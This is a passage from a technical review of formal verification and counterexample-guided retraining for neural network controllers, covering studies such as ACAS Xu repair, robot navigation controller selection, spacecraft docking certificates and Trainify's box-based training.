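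x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2)

The first four counterexamples are 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, and line 1 raises θ only to match each one. θ reaches 0.49 after 98 rounds and never gets past 1/2. If the verifier instead searches for the worst violation, it returns x = 1 in the first round, line 1 sets θ to 1, and the next check passes.

Every round in this example improves the network. The share of inputs that violate the property falls from 83 per cent after the first correction to 75 and then 70 per cent, but never drops below half. The example shows that successive rounds can improve a controller without ever producing a verified one.

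Only a contrived sequence of counterexamples stalls the process at 1/2. If the verifier returned a random violating input, the distance from θ to 1 would halve on average in each round and average about one millionth after 20 rounds. A margin of 0.01 would end the process whatever the verifier returned, because each correction would raise θ by more than 0.01, taking it past 1 after at most 100 corrections.

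Boetius and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice. They modified one verifier to either stop at the first violation or search for the worst, and used it to repair four kinds of network. The MNIST network classifies handwritten digits, and each repair had to make it robust to small changes in 25 images. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The CollisionDetection network predicts whether two particles will collide, and the fourth kind forms the first stage of a database index.

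| Networks | Repairs attempted | Succeeded with the worst violation | Succeeded with the first violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 28 | 34 |
| CollisionDetection | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Database index, first stage | 50 | 46 | 46 |

On MNIST and ACAS Xu, searching for the worst violation took fewer rounds more often than not, but each round took longer. The early-exit verifier was usually faster overall, and it repaired eight networks on which the worst-violation search ran out of time. Failed repairs hit the time limit or got stuck in line 1, where training could not correct all the counterexamples at once. None took unusually many rounds, so Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of the endless creep towards 1/2. Their correction step also aimed for a margin of 0.0001, which would have prevented it in the one-parameter example.

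The repairs did little damage elsewhere. The typical repaired ACAS Xu network gave the same advice as the original at about 99.6 per cent of the points on a large grid, excluding counterexamples. These results are encouraging for the cycle, but each property concerned only a single output of the network. None of the experiments repaired a closed-loop property or a controller trained by DRL.

### What the first pass proves

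A sound verifier's pass is valid however erratic the training was, which answers part of the doubt that Jin and colleagues raised in 2022.

A falsifier used instead of the verifier gives no such protection, because it can miss faults and pass a faulty controller. Boetius and colleagues tried a fast falsifier that follows the network's gradient towards a violation. On MNIST, it often sped up the repairs, with a verifier making the final check. On the ACAS Xu networks, it generally found no violations, although all 34 networks violated the property.

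Even a sound pass says nothing about whether the rounds before it helped. If each retraining is again a fresh draw with a one-in-ten chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in n rounds is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This gives 65 per cent for 10 rounds and 90 per cent for 22. A paper could truthfully report that its cycle had produced a verified controller in nine cases out of ten, even if the cycle did no better than drawing networks at random until one passed.

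The ACAS Xu repairs probably did more than redraw networks at random until one passed. The system has 45 networks in five groups of nine, one network for each class of encounter. The repairs targeted a property that forbids a network to rate "clear of conflict" as its worst option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. All nine networks in the first group satisfied it as originally trained, but only 2 of the other 36 did. If each round of repair had just redrawn a network with a 2-in-36 chance of passing, about 11 of the 34 faulty networks would still have failed after 20 rounds. The early-exit cycle repaired all 34 without unusually many rounds. This evidence is indirect, because Boetius and colleagues did not retrain any networks from scratch for comparison, and networks for different encounters may not be equally hard to train.

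### Selecting among 780 robot controllers

Repeated sampling can also be a method by itself, which means training many controllers and using the verifier to choose among them. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) does this for a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. The controller receives seven distance readings and the target's angle and distance. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons, like the mountain-car controller, and chooses among moving forward, turning left and turning right.

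They trained controllers with three algorithms (DoubleDQN, Reinforce and PPO), using 52 random seeds for each and saving the network at five points in every training run. This gave 780 controllers. All had reached the target in at least 96 per cent of attempts during training, so their success rates gave little reason to prefer one to another.

Amir and colleagues then verified six properties. Three forbid the robot from driving into an obstacle that is straight ahead or slightly to one side when it could turn instead. The other three forbid it from turning on the spot forever, either back and forth or in full circles to the left or right. The last column of the table shows how many times a controller satisfied one of the two full-circle properties and a later controller from the same training run violated it.

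| Algorithm | Controllers | No collision violations | Passed all six properties | Full-circle property gained, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleDQN | 260 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Reinforce | 260 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| PPO | 260 | 24 | 2 | 1 |

Only 2 of the 780 controllers passed. Even that count is generous, because Amir and colleagues recorded a violation only when the wrong action's score beat the others by a wide margin. A controller that passed could therefore still violate a property by a smaller margin. But the properties cover every combination of sensor readings within the stated ranges, so a controller could also fail because of readings that the robot may rarely meet. Amir and colleagues did use a physical robot to run controllers that had failed verification, and confirmed that they were flawed.

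The two controllers that passed still behaved differently. One could move forward when an obstacle ahead was just over 0.42 metres away, while the other did so only if the obstacle was at least 0.88 metres away. The more cautious one is likely to take longer routes and may fail to reach a target close to an obstacle. None of the six properties distinguishes between them, so choosing the better one required a further measurement.

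Sampling also takes many more draws when a controller must satisfy all six properties. About 9 per cent of the PPO controllers had no collision violations, close to the one in ten assumed above, so some 24 draws would give a 90 per cent chance of finding one. Only 2 of the 260 PPO controllers had no violations of any of the six properties, so the same chance would take about 300 draws. That estimate is rough because it rests on two successes and the five controllers from each run are not independent.

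Selecting controllers with a falsifier would have worked poorly. Amir and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack on the three collision properties of all 780 controllers, for a total of 2,340 checks. The verifier found violations in 2,126 of them, and the attack in only 1,421. The property failed in 705 of the 919 checks where the attack found nothing, so a controller that passed the attack on one of these properties was still more likely than not to violate it.

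The last column of the table comes closer than the studies of churn to measuring how often ordinary training destroys verified properties. It shows that such regressions happen under gradient training and that they depend on the algorithm. Amir and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its limit on how far each update can change the policy. That may be right, but PPO controllers also violated the full-circle properties less often, in 12 per cent of the checks that gave an answer, compared with 45 per cent for DoubleDQN. The regression count for DoubleDQN is probably too low, because more than half of its full-circle checks ran past the 12-hour limit. Five snapshots per run would also miss any property gained and then lost between two of them.

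### How to tell improvement from sampling

Amir and colleagues measured how often ordinary training produces a controller that passes verification, while Boetius and colleagues measured how often repair does. They used different networks and properties, so their results cannot be compared directly. A fair test would run the cycle and its alternatives on the same task with the same verifier. The cycle's advantage could have several causes, so the test would also need a separate control for each.

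| Control | What happens in each round | What it would mean if the cycle did better |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh retraining | Train a new controller from a new seed, then verify it | Continuing from the old controller with feedback works better than starting again |
| Longer training | Continue training the old controller without feedback, then verify it | The benefit does not come from extra training alone |
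| Random extra states | Continue training with as many added states as the cycle adds, chosen at random | The counterexamples themselves help |

*Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) reports a similar comparison for programs that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One version of the program only sampled new proof steps, while the other could also repair a failed step using the checker's error message. On the same 1,990 theorems, repair raised the success rate by 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on how many candidates the program could try. Nearly all of the gain came from the first repair attempt. The checker's feedback therefore helped modestly more than another sample would have, although the comparison matched only the number of sampled candidates, and repair attempts took extra computing time.

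Comparisons between the cycle and fresh training should allow each the same computing time, including verification. Suppose training a controller from scratch takes 10 hours, a round of retraining takes 2 and each verification takes 3. In 130 hours, one can train and verify ten fresh controllers. If each has a one-in-ten chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. The same time allows one fresh controller and 23 rounds of retraining, all verified. The cycle would then match fresh training if each later round had only a 4 per cent chance of passing. It can be worth using even when a retrained controller is less likely to pass than a new one, because retraining takes less time. A study should therefore report separately whether the cycle saves time and whether its rounds improve the controller.

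The test also needs many seeds. If the cycle succeeded in five runs out of five and fresh retraining in two out of five, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 65 to 85 per cent would take about 70 runs of each method, so small tasks are the practical place to start.

A successful run stops at the first controller that passes verification, so it always ends with its best result. The last controller will therefore look better than the first even if each round is a random draw. Researchers can avoid this bias by continuing every run for a fixed number of rounds, even though a user would stop at the first pass.

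Under repeated sampling alone, the pass rate in each round stays constant if all runs are equally hard. If some are harder than others, the rate among the remaining runs falls, because the easy ones pass first and drop out. A pass rate that clearly rises from round to round therefore cannot come from repeated sampling alone. Longer training could also cause such a rise, so the second control is necessary.

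Finally, each round needs a log of the properties that the controller gained and lost. The total alone can hide regressions, as with the 13 pieces of the mountain car's starting range. Suppose each retraining produces a controller that passes on each piece independently with probability 12/13. The expected total is 12 in every round, but on average each round gains about 0.9 pieces and loses about 0.9. A cycle that preserved its earlier proofs would show gains and hardly any losses. If gains and losses balance over many rounds, the cycle is making no progress on that measure.

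The log should record "unknown" and "violated" as separate results, because a piece that goes from unknown to proved may only have become easier to verify, with no change in how the car drives. The log should also include some properties that the cycle never uses as feedback, since a cycle could satisfy the listed properties by breaking others that nobody checks. For instance, Boetius and colleagues repaired networks to satisfy one ACAS Xu property and reported how closely they still agreed with the originals, but not whether the system's other safety properties still held.

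## Retraining on counterexamples

The most direct way to use a counterexample is to add it to the training data, often with some nearby points, and train again. In most studies of this method, the training also produces a certificate, which makes the property much easier to check.

### Lyapunov and barrier conditions

The controllers in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) took at least 50 steps on average to dock a simulated spacecraft, so checking a whole run directly would mean handling about 50 linked copies of the network. A certificate, which is a function of the state, avoids this because its conditions concern only one state or one step at a time but imply a property of the whole run.

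A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state x*. It resembles the energy of a system with friction, which falls until everything is at rest. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) under the controller, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, require essentially the following on a set of states that the system never leaves:

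V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other state x

∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other state x

The last line means that V falls along every path the system can take.

A barrier function h proves that a system stays safe. It is negative at every unsafe state, and Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, require that at every permitted state x some available action makes h change at a rate of at least

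dh/dt ≥ −γh(x)

where γ is a positive constant. Well inside the region where h is positive, h may fall. At the edge of that region h is zero, so the action must keep it from falling any further. A controller that always chooses such an action never leaves the region.

### The loop on a docking spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues combined both ideas in one certificate. Their spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg and thrusters that push with up to 1 newton along each of two axes. It starts at rest in a square around another craft and must reach a smaller square, 0.7 metres wide, at the centre. A state is unsafe if the spacecraft is more than a metre outside the starting square or exceeds a speed limit, which is 0.2 metres per second at the centre and rises slightly with distance.

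The certificate V has to meet three conditions, for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

- Start: V(x) ≤ β at every starting state x.
- Unsafe: V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state x.
- Decrease: V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε at every state x outside the target with V(x) ≤ β, where x′ is the next state.

V begins at β or below and falls at every step, so it never reaches α, and the craft never becomes unsafe. V also has a lowest value, so it cannot fall forever, and the craft must eventually reach the target. Mandal and colleagues set β to 1 and ε to 10⁻⁷. At that rate, V could take ten million steps to fall by 1, so the proof guarantees that the craft arrives but gives no useful deadline.

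The training goes as follows:

1. Train a controller by ordinary DRL, here with PPO.
2. Train the controller and the certificate together on sampled states until they meet the conditions at every sample.
3. Run Marabou, a sound and complete verifier for neural networks, on the conditions. If it finds no counterexample, stop.
4. Sample several states near the counterexample, add them to the data and go back to line 2.

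The loss in line 2 penalises violations and nothing else. For the decrease condition, the penalty at a sample is

ReLU(δ + ε + V(x′) − V(x))

which is zero only if V falls by at least δ + ε. The margin δ is about 0.0001. This retraining therefore differs from the kind that Jin and colleagues doubted, because it no longer pursues the reward and its loss measures the property directly, though only at the samples. After the first round, Mandal and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a fiftieth, so that the networks would not fit the counterexamples too closely.

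Mandal and colleagues ran the basic loop five times for each of five starting squares, with a limit of 12 hours per run. Only 1 of the 25 runs produced a verified controller, after eight rounds. They then simplified the task by fixing V at −10 throughout the target and at 1.2 in every unsafe state, so the network had to learn V only for the remaining states. This change, which they call filtering, makes the unsafe condition hold automatically.

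| Starting square reaches | Verified without filtering | Verified with filtering | Average rounds with filtering | Average time with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m each way | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.6 | 1.4 hours |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4.8 | 1.9 hours |
| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 hours |
| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | – |

The averages cover only successful runs, which is why the 3-metre square seems to need the fewest rounds. Both versions used the same loop, verifier and time limit, so the difference between 1 and 12 successes in 25 comes from how the researchers posed the problem rather than from repetition.

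To cover larger squares, Mandal and colleagues used several controllers in sequence. They verified one for a small square, then trained another to bring the craft from a larger square into the region that the first certificate covers, and repeated this for still larger squares. A simple rule switches between the controllers in flight. With five stages they reached a square extending 11 metres each way, and all 80 runs that added a stage to an existing one succeeded. The reported time of 5.7 hours for that square counts only the fastest of the five runs at each stage, and the sequence begins with the 3-metre square, where three of the five runs had failed. Adding a stage cannot cause regressions in earlier ones, because the earlier controllers keep their parameters and their proofs remain valid.

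The number of rounds gives some indication of whether retraining did more than redraw the networks at random. The 80 runs took 3.6 rounds on average. If the chance of passing were the same in every round, it would be about 28 per cent, and about 22 runs would have passed their first check. The published minimum, average and maximum for each task imply that at most 9 did. Later checks succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. Repeated sampling alone is unlikely to produce such a rise, but the additional training or the lower learning rate could have produced it, and Mandal and colleagues ran no control to rule these out.

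Mandal and colleagues also trained PPO controllers of several sizes by ordinary training, without a counterexample loop, and simulated 4,000 flights with each. Nearly all the controllers docked reliably, but a network with two layers of 16 neurons kept to the speed limit in only 30 per cent of flights, one with layers of 32 in 5 per cent, and one with layers of 64 in all of them. This erratic pattern may reflect chance differences between single training runs. They did not report verifying any of these controllers, so it is unknown whether the 64-neuron network would have passed verification without the loop.

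### Why data near a counterexample may or may not generalise

The two-parameter controller from earlier, u(x) = w·x − v·ReLU(x − 1), shows how neighbouring samples help. With w = 0.9, it violates the requirement that u(x) be at least 0.5 for every x from 0.5 to 1. Suppose the verifier returns x = 0.53. If retraining corrects the output only at this state, w rises to 0.943, and the controller still violates the requirement at every x in the range below 0.53. If retraining also includes a neighbour at x = 0.51 and aims for an output of 0.51 there instead of 0.5, w rises to 1 and the controller meets the requirement across the whole range.

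The correction spreads because a parameter update usually changes the output by almost the same amount at nearby states. This no longer holds where a ReLU unit switches on or off between two states. It also doesn't help if the violations lie in several separate regions, since data from one region contain no information about the others. Unless the data also include states from farther away, the update can cause violations there, just as raising w to 1 broke the controller's other requirement. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in training barrier functions, where improvements at some points cause violations at others and the training can get stuck.

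Samples alone could not cover the state space. If the fall in V changes by at most 1 per metre of change in the craft's position, a sample that meets the decrease condition with the spacecraft study's margin of 0.0001 guarantees the condition only within a tenth of a millimetre. Covering the smallest starting square this finely would take around 100 million samples for a single velocity. The successful runs passed after a few rounds, so their networks must have generalised much further than the margin guarantees, which only the verifier could establish.

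Even a spurious counterexample can be useful, because the extra data may increase the margin and so help a coarse verifier reach a proof.

### Violations before and after

Wang and colleagues measured how much of the state space still violated the barrier condition. They trained a network with 36 hidden neurons to act as a barrier function for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep from falling too far to either side. Their verifier divides the states into boxes, computes bounds on the condition in each, and splits any box that it cannot prove until the boxes reach a minimum size. The researchers then add the centres of the boxes that remain unproven to the training data, though some of these points may not actually violate the condition.

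After 200 passes through a fixed set of 100,000 points, the network violated the condition in visible patches. Wang and colleagues then resumed training with counterexamples, and the verifier accepted the network after 240 passes. A test on a grid of a million points found no violations. Wang and colleagues did not continue training on the fixed data alone for as long, so the longer training might account for part of the improvement.

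For comparison, they ran a loop in which an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, supplied the counterexamples. That loop reached its limit of 100 rounds after 5,312 seconds, with 0.77 per cent of grid points still in violation. The box method needed 1,214 seconds. One likely reason is that the solver returned only a few counterexamples per round, while the box method returned every region it could not verify. A third method used no counterexamples and started from a hand-chosen safe region and a million fixed points. It took 585 seconds and left 0.0013 per cent of grid points in violation. Training on fixed data can therefore nearly eliminate violations in less time, but the result is unproven and the region it keeps safe was smaller.

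Wang and colleagues also used a barrier function to correct a controller's actions while PPO trained it to steer a robot around obstacles. The robot never collided during training, but it did with plain PPO. The barrier function also ruled out some safe actions, so the average reward levelled off at a lower value than with plain PPO.

### Flying in formation

The best comparison with ordinary training comes from a study without a formal verifier. Roy, Smolka and colleagues (2020) taught a network to steer each of seven simulated flyers so that the group formed a V, in *Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation*. The network learned by imitating a slow controller that used information about the whole group and planned ahead. They then tested the network from 10,000 random starts. They took the first 10 to 35 states of every failed flight, ran the slow controller from each one, and trained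 the network on the results.

They used only the early states because the network's own mistakes often lead to later states that a better controller would never reach, such as a group that has split in two. The final success rate was 95.2 per cent when they took 35 states from each failed flight and 93.0 per cent when they took 10.

The procedure ends when a round no longer raises the success rate on a new batch of 10,000 starts. In the best experiment, the rate rose from 90.1 per cent to 93.0, 93.9, 94.5 and 95.2, then stayed at 95.2. The gains shrink and stop well short of 100 per cent, so this loop would not have ended if it had required a controller that never fails. In all four reported experiments, the last two rates agree to two decimal places. Such agreement would be very unlikely for different networks tested on different random starts, so these figures are weak evidence of what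 the last round did.

As a control, Roy and colleagues also trained a network on an equal number of samples from random starts.

| Training samples | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 161,000 from random starts | 85.1% |
| 350,000 from random starts | 90.1% |
| About 1.1 million from random starts | 90.5% |
| About 1.1 million, all but 350,000 of them from failed flights | 95.2% |

Increasing the random samples from 350,000 to 1.1 million raised the success rate by less than half a percentage point, while the same number of samples from failed flights raised it by five points. With 15 flyers, a number neither network had trained on, the network trained with counterexamples succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.7 per cent for the other. The data for the two networks took similar computing time. The slow controller takes about 1.7 seconds per step and the network about 1.5 milliseconds,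 so the additional test flights added little computing time.

This is good evidence that counterexamples can be more useful than other data, but it comes from only one network per setting. The method also relies on a teacher that can supply the right action at each failed state. DRL has no such teacher, so adding a failed state only gives the controller more training there.

### Violations that survive training

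Li and colleagues tested whether counterexamples alone are enough. They trained a controller and a Lyapunov function in two stages. In the first, they estimated the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system settles at its target. They used a theorem by Zubov that describes a function whose value is below 1 inside this region and approaches 1 at its edge, so they could use the network's values to choose samples inside and outside the region. In the second stage, they searched for counterexamples by following the gradient towards a violation, and retrained on them.

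Each stage was tried alone on a cart that balances a pole. The table shows how often the resulting controllers passed three tests, only the last of which is a proof.

| Training | Simulated runs all settle | Gradient search finds no violation | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Counterexamples only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |

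Li and colleagues explain that counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them unless training begins from a good starting point. When it did, the counterexample stage turned controllers that already worked in simulation into ones with a proof. They did not test whether a longer first stage would have done the same. On the seven systems with two or four state variables, the full method succeeded with all five random seeds, while the other certificate methods they tried succeeded with one to five seeds.

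Part of that success comes from adjusting the claim to fit the controller. Small violations tend to survive near the target and near the edge of the region, so the verifier checks the decrease condition only where

c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂

If the method finds a counterexample close to either limit, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ to exclude that counterexample and continues. The proof remains valid, but it covers fewer starting states and shows only that the system enters and stays in a small region around the target. A study that counts passes should also report the size of the verified region, as Li and colleagues do, because the number of passes could rise when the region shrinks even if the controller hasn't improved.

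The method did not produce a full proof for systems with more state variables. For a drone with twelve state variables, a longer gradient search kept finding violations even after prolonged retraining, although more than a million simulated flights all settled at the target. Such violations may reflect a flaw in the certificate rather than the controller, because V can rise briefly along a path that still ends at the target.

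The region around the target also causes trouble for other methods, because V and its rate of change both approach zero there and approximate bounds cannot determine their signs. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, cut out a small ball around the target and treat it separately. Their method first estimates the system's equations from measurements. It then trains on counterexamples from fast searches and runs the slow verifier only once those searches find no more. If the verifier finds a violation, training resumes with samples from around it.

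The method produced controllers for the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system, and for a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air. Hu and colleagues report that both controllers passed the final check, but they don't report how many rounds this took, whether any attempts failed, or how the method compares with ordinary training. Their argument for the region around the target also has a gap. It needs an upper bound on how sharply the dynamics curve in that region, but they use the largest value at sampled points, which can be lower than the true maximum.

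### Counterexamples as corrections in reinforcement learning

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026) use counterexamples without a certificate. The verifier acts as an expert whose counterexamples correct the policy during training. They tested this on Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, and on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Success rates rose, and training took up to 70 per cent fewer episodes. The episode count excludes the verifier's running time, so it does not by itself show that total computing time fell.

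An earlier paper from the same group, *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods* (2023), describes a simpler version in which the agent stores a separate value for every state and action in a table instead of using a neural network. On 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids, ordinary training almost never produced an agent that reached the goal, while training with trajectories from a model checker did much better. Some of the advantage probably comes from the model checker's complete map of the lake, which the ordinary agent has to discover by chance. Correcting one entry in a table also leaves the others unchanged, so we can learn little from these results about the difficulty that Jin and colleagues raised, which comes from parameters that many states share.

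### A controller redesigned after a failed check

Engineers can also use counterexamples themselves, to decide what to change. The companion to the spacecraft study, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, began with an existing docking controller that had two layers of 256 neurons. The property they checked was that after some number of steps k, either the craft's distance from the target or its speed has fallen by more than a fixed amount:

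|xₖ| + |yₖ| < |x₀| + |y₀| − ε, or the same for the two velocities

They used k-induction, which here means checking the property from every state in a region for k = 1, 2 and so on up to 20, stopping at the first k for which it holds.

The original controller was slow to verify and had counterexamples in many regions for every k they tried. In one of them, the craft started about 0.7 metres from the target, moved steadily away, and turned back only after many steps. Mandal and colleagues did not add such states to the training data. They redesigned the controller and its training:

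- The craft started training within 5 metres of the target instead of 150, and had to come within 0.25 metres instead of 0.5.
- The controller no longer received its speed and the current speed limit as inputs, only its position and its velocity along each axis.
- The reward for approaching the target now used |x| + |y|, the same distance as in the property.
- The two layers shrank from 256 neurons to 20 and used ReLU units, which the verifier could handle.

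The new controller flew almost straight to the target from the same starting point. The researchers had divided the states into 71 regions, covering positions up to 25 metres away along each axis, and the controller passed in all of them. The value of k averaged 5 and never exceeded 12. Regions near the target were the hardest and needed the finest division.

The verified property does not guarantee docking. It implies that the craft will at some point move closer to the target, but not that it will keep doing so, and Mandal and colleagues left the proof of that to later work. The result also provides little evidence about retraining, because the controller was a new one trained from scratch. It had 20 neurons per layer instead of 256, so it could not reuse the earlier network's parameters. The smaller network, the fresh training, the easier task, or a reward that matched the property could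 each explain the result.

### Comparisons, failed runs and regressions

Few of these studies included the controls that would separate the effect of counterexamples from that of longer training or a new design.

| Study | Comparison with ordinary training | Failed runs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, certificates | Simulated PPO controllers, not verified and not at equal computing time | Yes, for every task |
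| Mandal and colleagues, k-induction | Original controller, with several design changes at once | The original controller's failures and other verification methods that did not work |
| Wang and colleagues | Fixed data, not at equal computing time | For the loop with the SMT solver |
| Roy and colleagues | Equal number of training samples | Failed flights in each round, but one network per setting |
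| Li and colleagues | Each training stage alone, not at equal computing time | Yes, over five seeds |

None of the five studies recorded regressions, meaning earlier successes or proofs that were lost in retraining. Roy and colleagues drew new starting states for every test, so their success rates cannot show which earlier successes a round lost. Li and colleagues tried to prevent such losses by penalising changes to V at the target and at the edge of the training region, but did not measure whether any occurred. The method of Wang and colleagues comes closest to recording regressions. Its verifier already lists all the boxes it could not prove in each round, so comparing each list with the previous one would show how many proofs a round of retraining had destroyed.

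## Refining the state grid or the reward when verification fails

After a failed check, Trainify changes how finely the controller distinguishes between states, rather than adding counterexamples to the training data. A later system, Reintrainer, changes the reward. In the Reintrainer study's re-test, Trainify did no better than ordinary training.

### One action for each box

A closed loop is hard to check partly because an ordinary controller can output a different action at every state. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian et al., 2022) removes this difficulty by dividing the state space into boxes and training the network to choose one action for each box.

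In the mountain car task, one such box contains every state with a position from 0 to 0.2 and a velocity from 0 to 0.02. The network receives the four limits of the box as its inputs instead of the car's own position and velocity. A car at position 0.05 with velocity 0.01 therefore gets the same action as a car at position 0.15 with velocity 0.003. The action moves the actual car, which earns its reward as usual, so standard DRL algorithms need hardly any changes. The full cycle goes as follows:

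1. Divide the state space into coarse boxes and train the controller on them.
2. Beginning with the boxes that contain the starting states, compute which boxes the system can enter next, and build a graph of all these moves.
3. Check the properties on every path through the graph with a model checker. If they all hold, stop.
4. Split the boxes where a property fails, resume training on the finer grid and go back to line 2.

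Suppose that in the box above the network chooses an action that adds 0.001 to the velocity at each step. Gravity changes the velocity by −0.0025 cos(3p). After one step, every car from this box has a position between 0 and 0.22 and a velocity between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (Jin and colleagues print −0.0035 to 0.0165, apparently because of a sign error.) If the neighbouring boxes are the same size, the rectangle formed by these ranges overlaps four boxes, including the original, so the graph gets an arrow from the original box to each of them.

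The rectangle includes some combinations of position and velocity that no car from the box can have, so the graph contains paths that no real car can take. These extra paths can make a property fail but can never make it hold, because every property that Trainify accepts is a claim about all paths. The proof does depend on the rectangle being large enough. Trainify computes the rectangle's limits with a numerical optimiser, and if the optimiser stopped at a local maximum, the graph could lack a path that a real car can take.

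The verifier needs only one action from the network for each box and doesn't have to examine the network's internals, so the network's size barely affects how long checking takes. To prove that the car always reaches the hilltop, Trainify needed 27 seconds per round for a network with two layers of 16 neurons and 29 seconds for one with two layers of 200. Verisig 2.0, a later version of Ivanov and colleagues' tool, has to follow the calculations inside the network. It took about 46 and 3,709 seconds on ordinary controllers of the same two sizes.

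### Spurious counterexamples

The arrow from the box back to itself produces a spurious counterexample to the hilltop property. In the graph, the car can follow this arrow forever and never reach the top. A real car can't stay in the box, because gravity is stronger than the chosen action throughout it and reduces the car's velocity by at least 0.00106 at every step. Within 19 steps, the velocity is negative and the car has left the box.

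Jin and colleagues split every box where a property failed and accepted that this would take more rounds. They did not try to tell spurious counterexamples from real ones, because that would require knowing which starting state led to the violation, and the boxes do not show this.

To limit the number of new boxes, Jin and colleagues split only along the variables that appear in the property. The hilltop property involves only position, so their example box splits into one with positions from 0 to 0.1 and another from 0.1 to 0.2, both with velocities from 0 to 0.02. This split doesn't remove the loop. A car at rest keeps its position for one step, while a faster car keeps a positive velocity, so the rectangle for each slice still overlaps that slice, however narrow it is. Splitting the velocity into intervals narrower than about 0.001 would remove the loop. They did verify the hilltop property,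 so they presumably started with a grid finer in velocity than the one in their example.

The idea of splitting only where a check fails comes from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique for verifying hardware and software. That technique checks a fixed system, so a finer division can only remove paths that the real system cannot take, whereas Trainify's controller changes in every round. Each half of a split box is a new input to the network, and retraining adjusts parameters that all the boxes share. The verifier therefore has to rebuild the graph after each round, and a property that held earlier may fail. Trainify's creators criticized verifying after training as unpredictable, but their method has the same problem, and they did not prove that its cycle ends.

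The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Ten intervals per variable make 100 boxes for two variables, 10,000 for four and a million for six. On the two tasks with four state variables, Trainify's verifier took between 19 and 54 minutes per round, compared with at most 89 seconds on the smaller tasks. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) applied training on boxes to seven tasks with two to six variables, and merged neighbouring boxes during verification to slow the growth in their number. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, who include some of Trainify's creators, still named inaccurate results and limited scalability as the main weaknesses of verification for DRL.

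### Trainify's own evaluation

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six standard control tasks:

- the mountain car
- a pendulum that has to swing up and stay upright
- CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole
- B1 and B2, two small nonlinear systems that have to reach a target region
- Tora, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside

The Trainify evaluation used one or two properties and one or two network sizes for each task, which gave 16 cases. Trainify produced a verified controller in all 16, and simulation found no violations.

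For comparison, they trained ordinary controllers with the same algorithms and number of episodes. An ordinary controller may choose different actions within one box, so Trainify's verifier can't check it. They used Verisig 2.0 instead, which proved the property in only 8 of the 16 cases.

| Result of Verisig 2.0 on ordinary controllers | Cases | Cases with violations in simulation |
|---|---|---|
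| Proved | 8 | 0 |
| Unknown | 2 | 2 |
| Property not supported | 6 | 1 |

The difference between 16 and 8 greatly overstates how much more reliable the Trainify controllers were. Six of the eight proofs are missing because Verisig 2.0 could not handle that kind of property, regardless of the controller. Simulation showed real faults in three cases, two on B2 and one on CartPole. In the other five, the ordinary controller may well have satisfied the property. These results are good evidence that training on boxes makes controllers easier to verify, but much weaker evidence that it makes them behave better.

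The CartPole case shows why a high reward is not enough. The ordinary controller averaged the maximum reward of 500 over 100 test runs, yet it violated the property 12 times in simulation. Jin and colleagues did not state how many simulated runs they checked for violations, so the failure rate is unknown.

Trainify, which trains on boxes, earned a higher average reward than ordinary training in four of ten combinations of task and network size, an equal reward in four and a lower one in two. Most differences were small. Its controllers also lost reward more slowly when the researchers added moderate random noise to the states. A slightly wrong reading often falls in the same box as the true state, so the action stays the same. Larger boxes gave more of this protection, which is a reason not to split them unnecessarily.

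None of these results isolates the effect of repetition. Jin and colleagues reported the average time per round but not the number of rounds. If a controller passed its first check, splitting and retraining contributed nothing. Training controllers on a fixed grid and verifying them once would have been a useful comparison, because using one action per box might account for the whole result.

### Measuring how badly a property fails

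A failed check in Trainify shows where to split the state grid, but not how far the controller is from passing. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024, revised 2025) uses the verifier to measure that distance. Its training system, Reintrainer, works with ordinary networks and doesn't need the grid's boxes.

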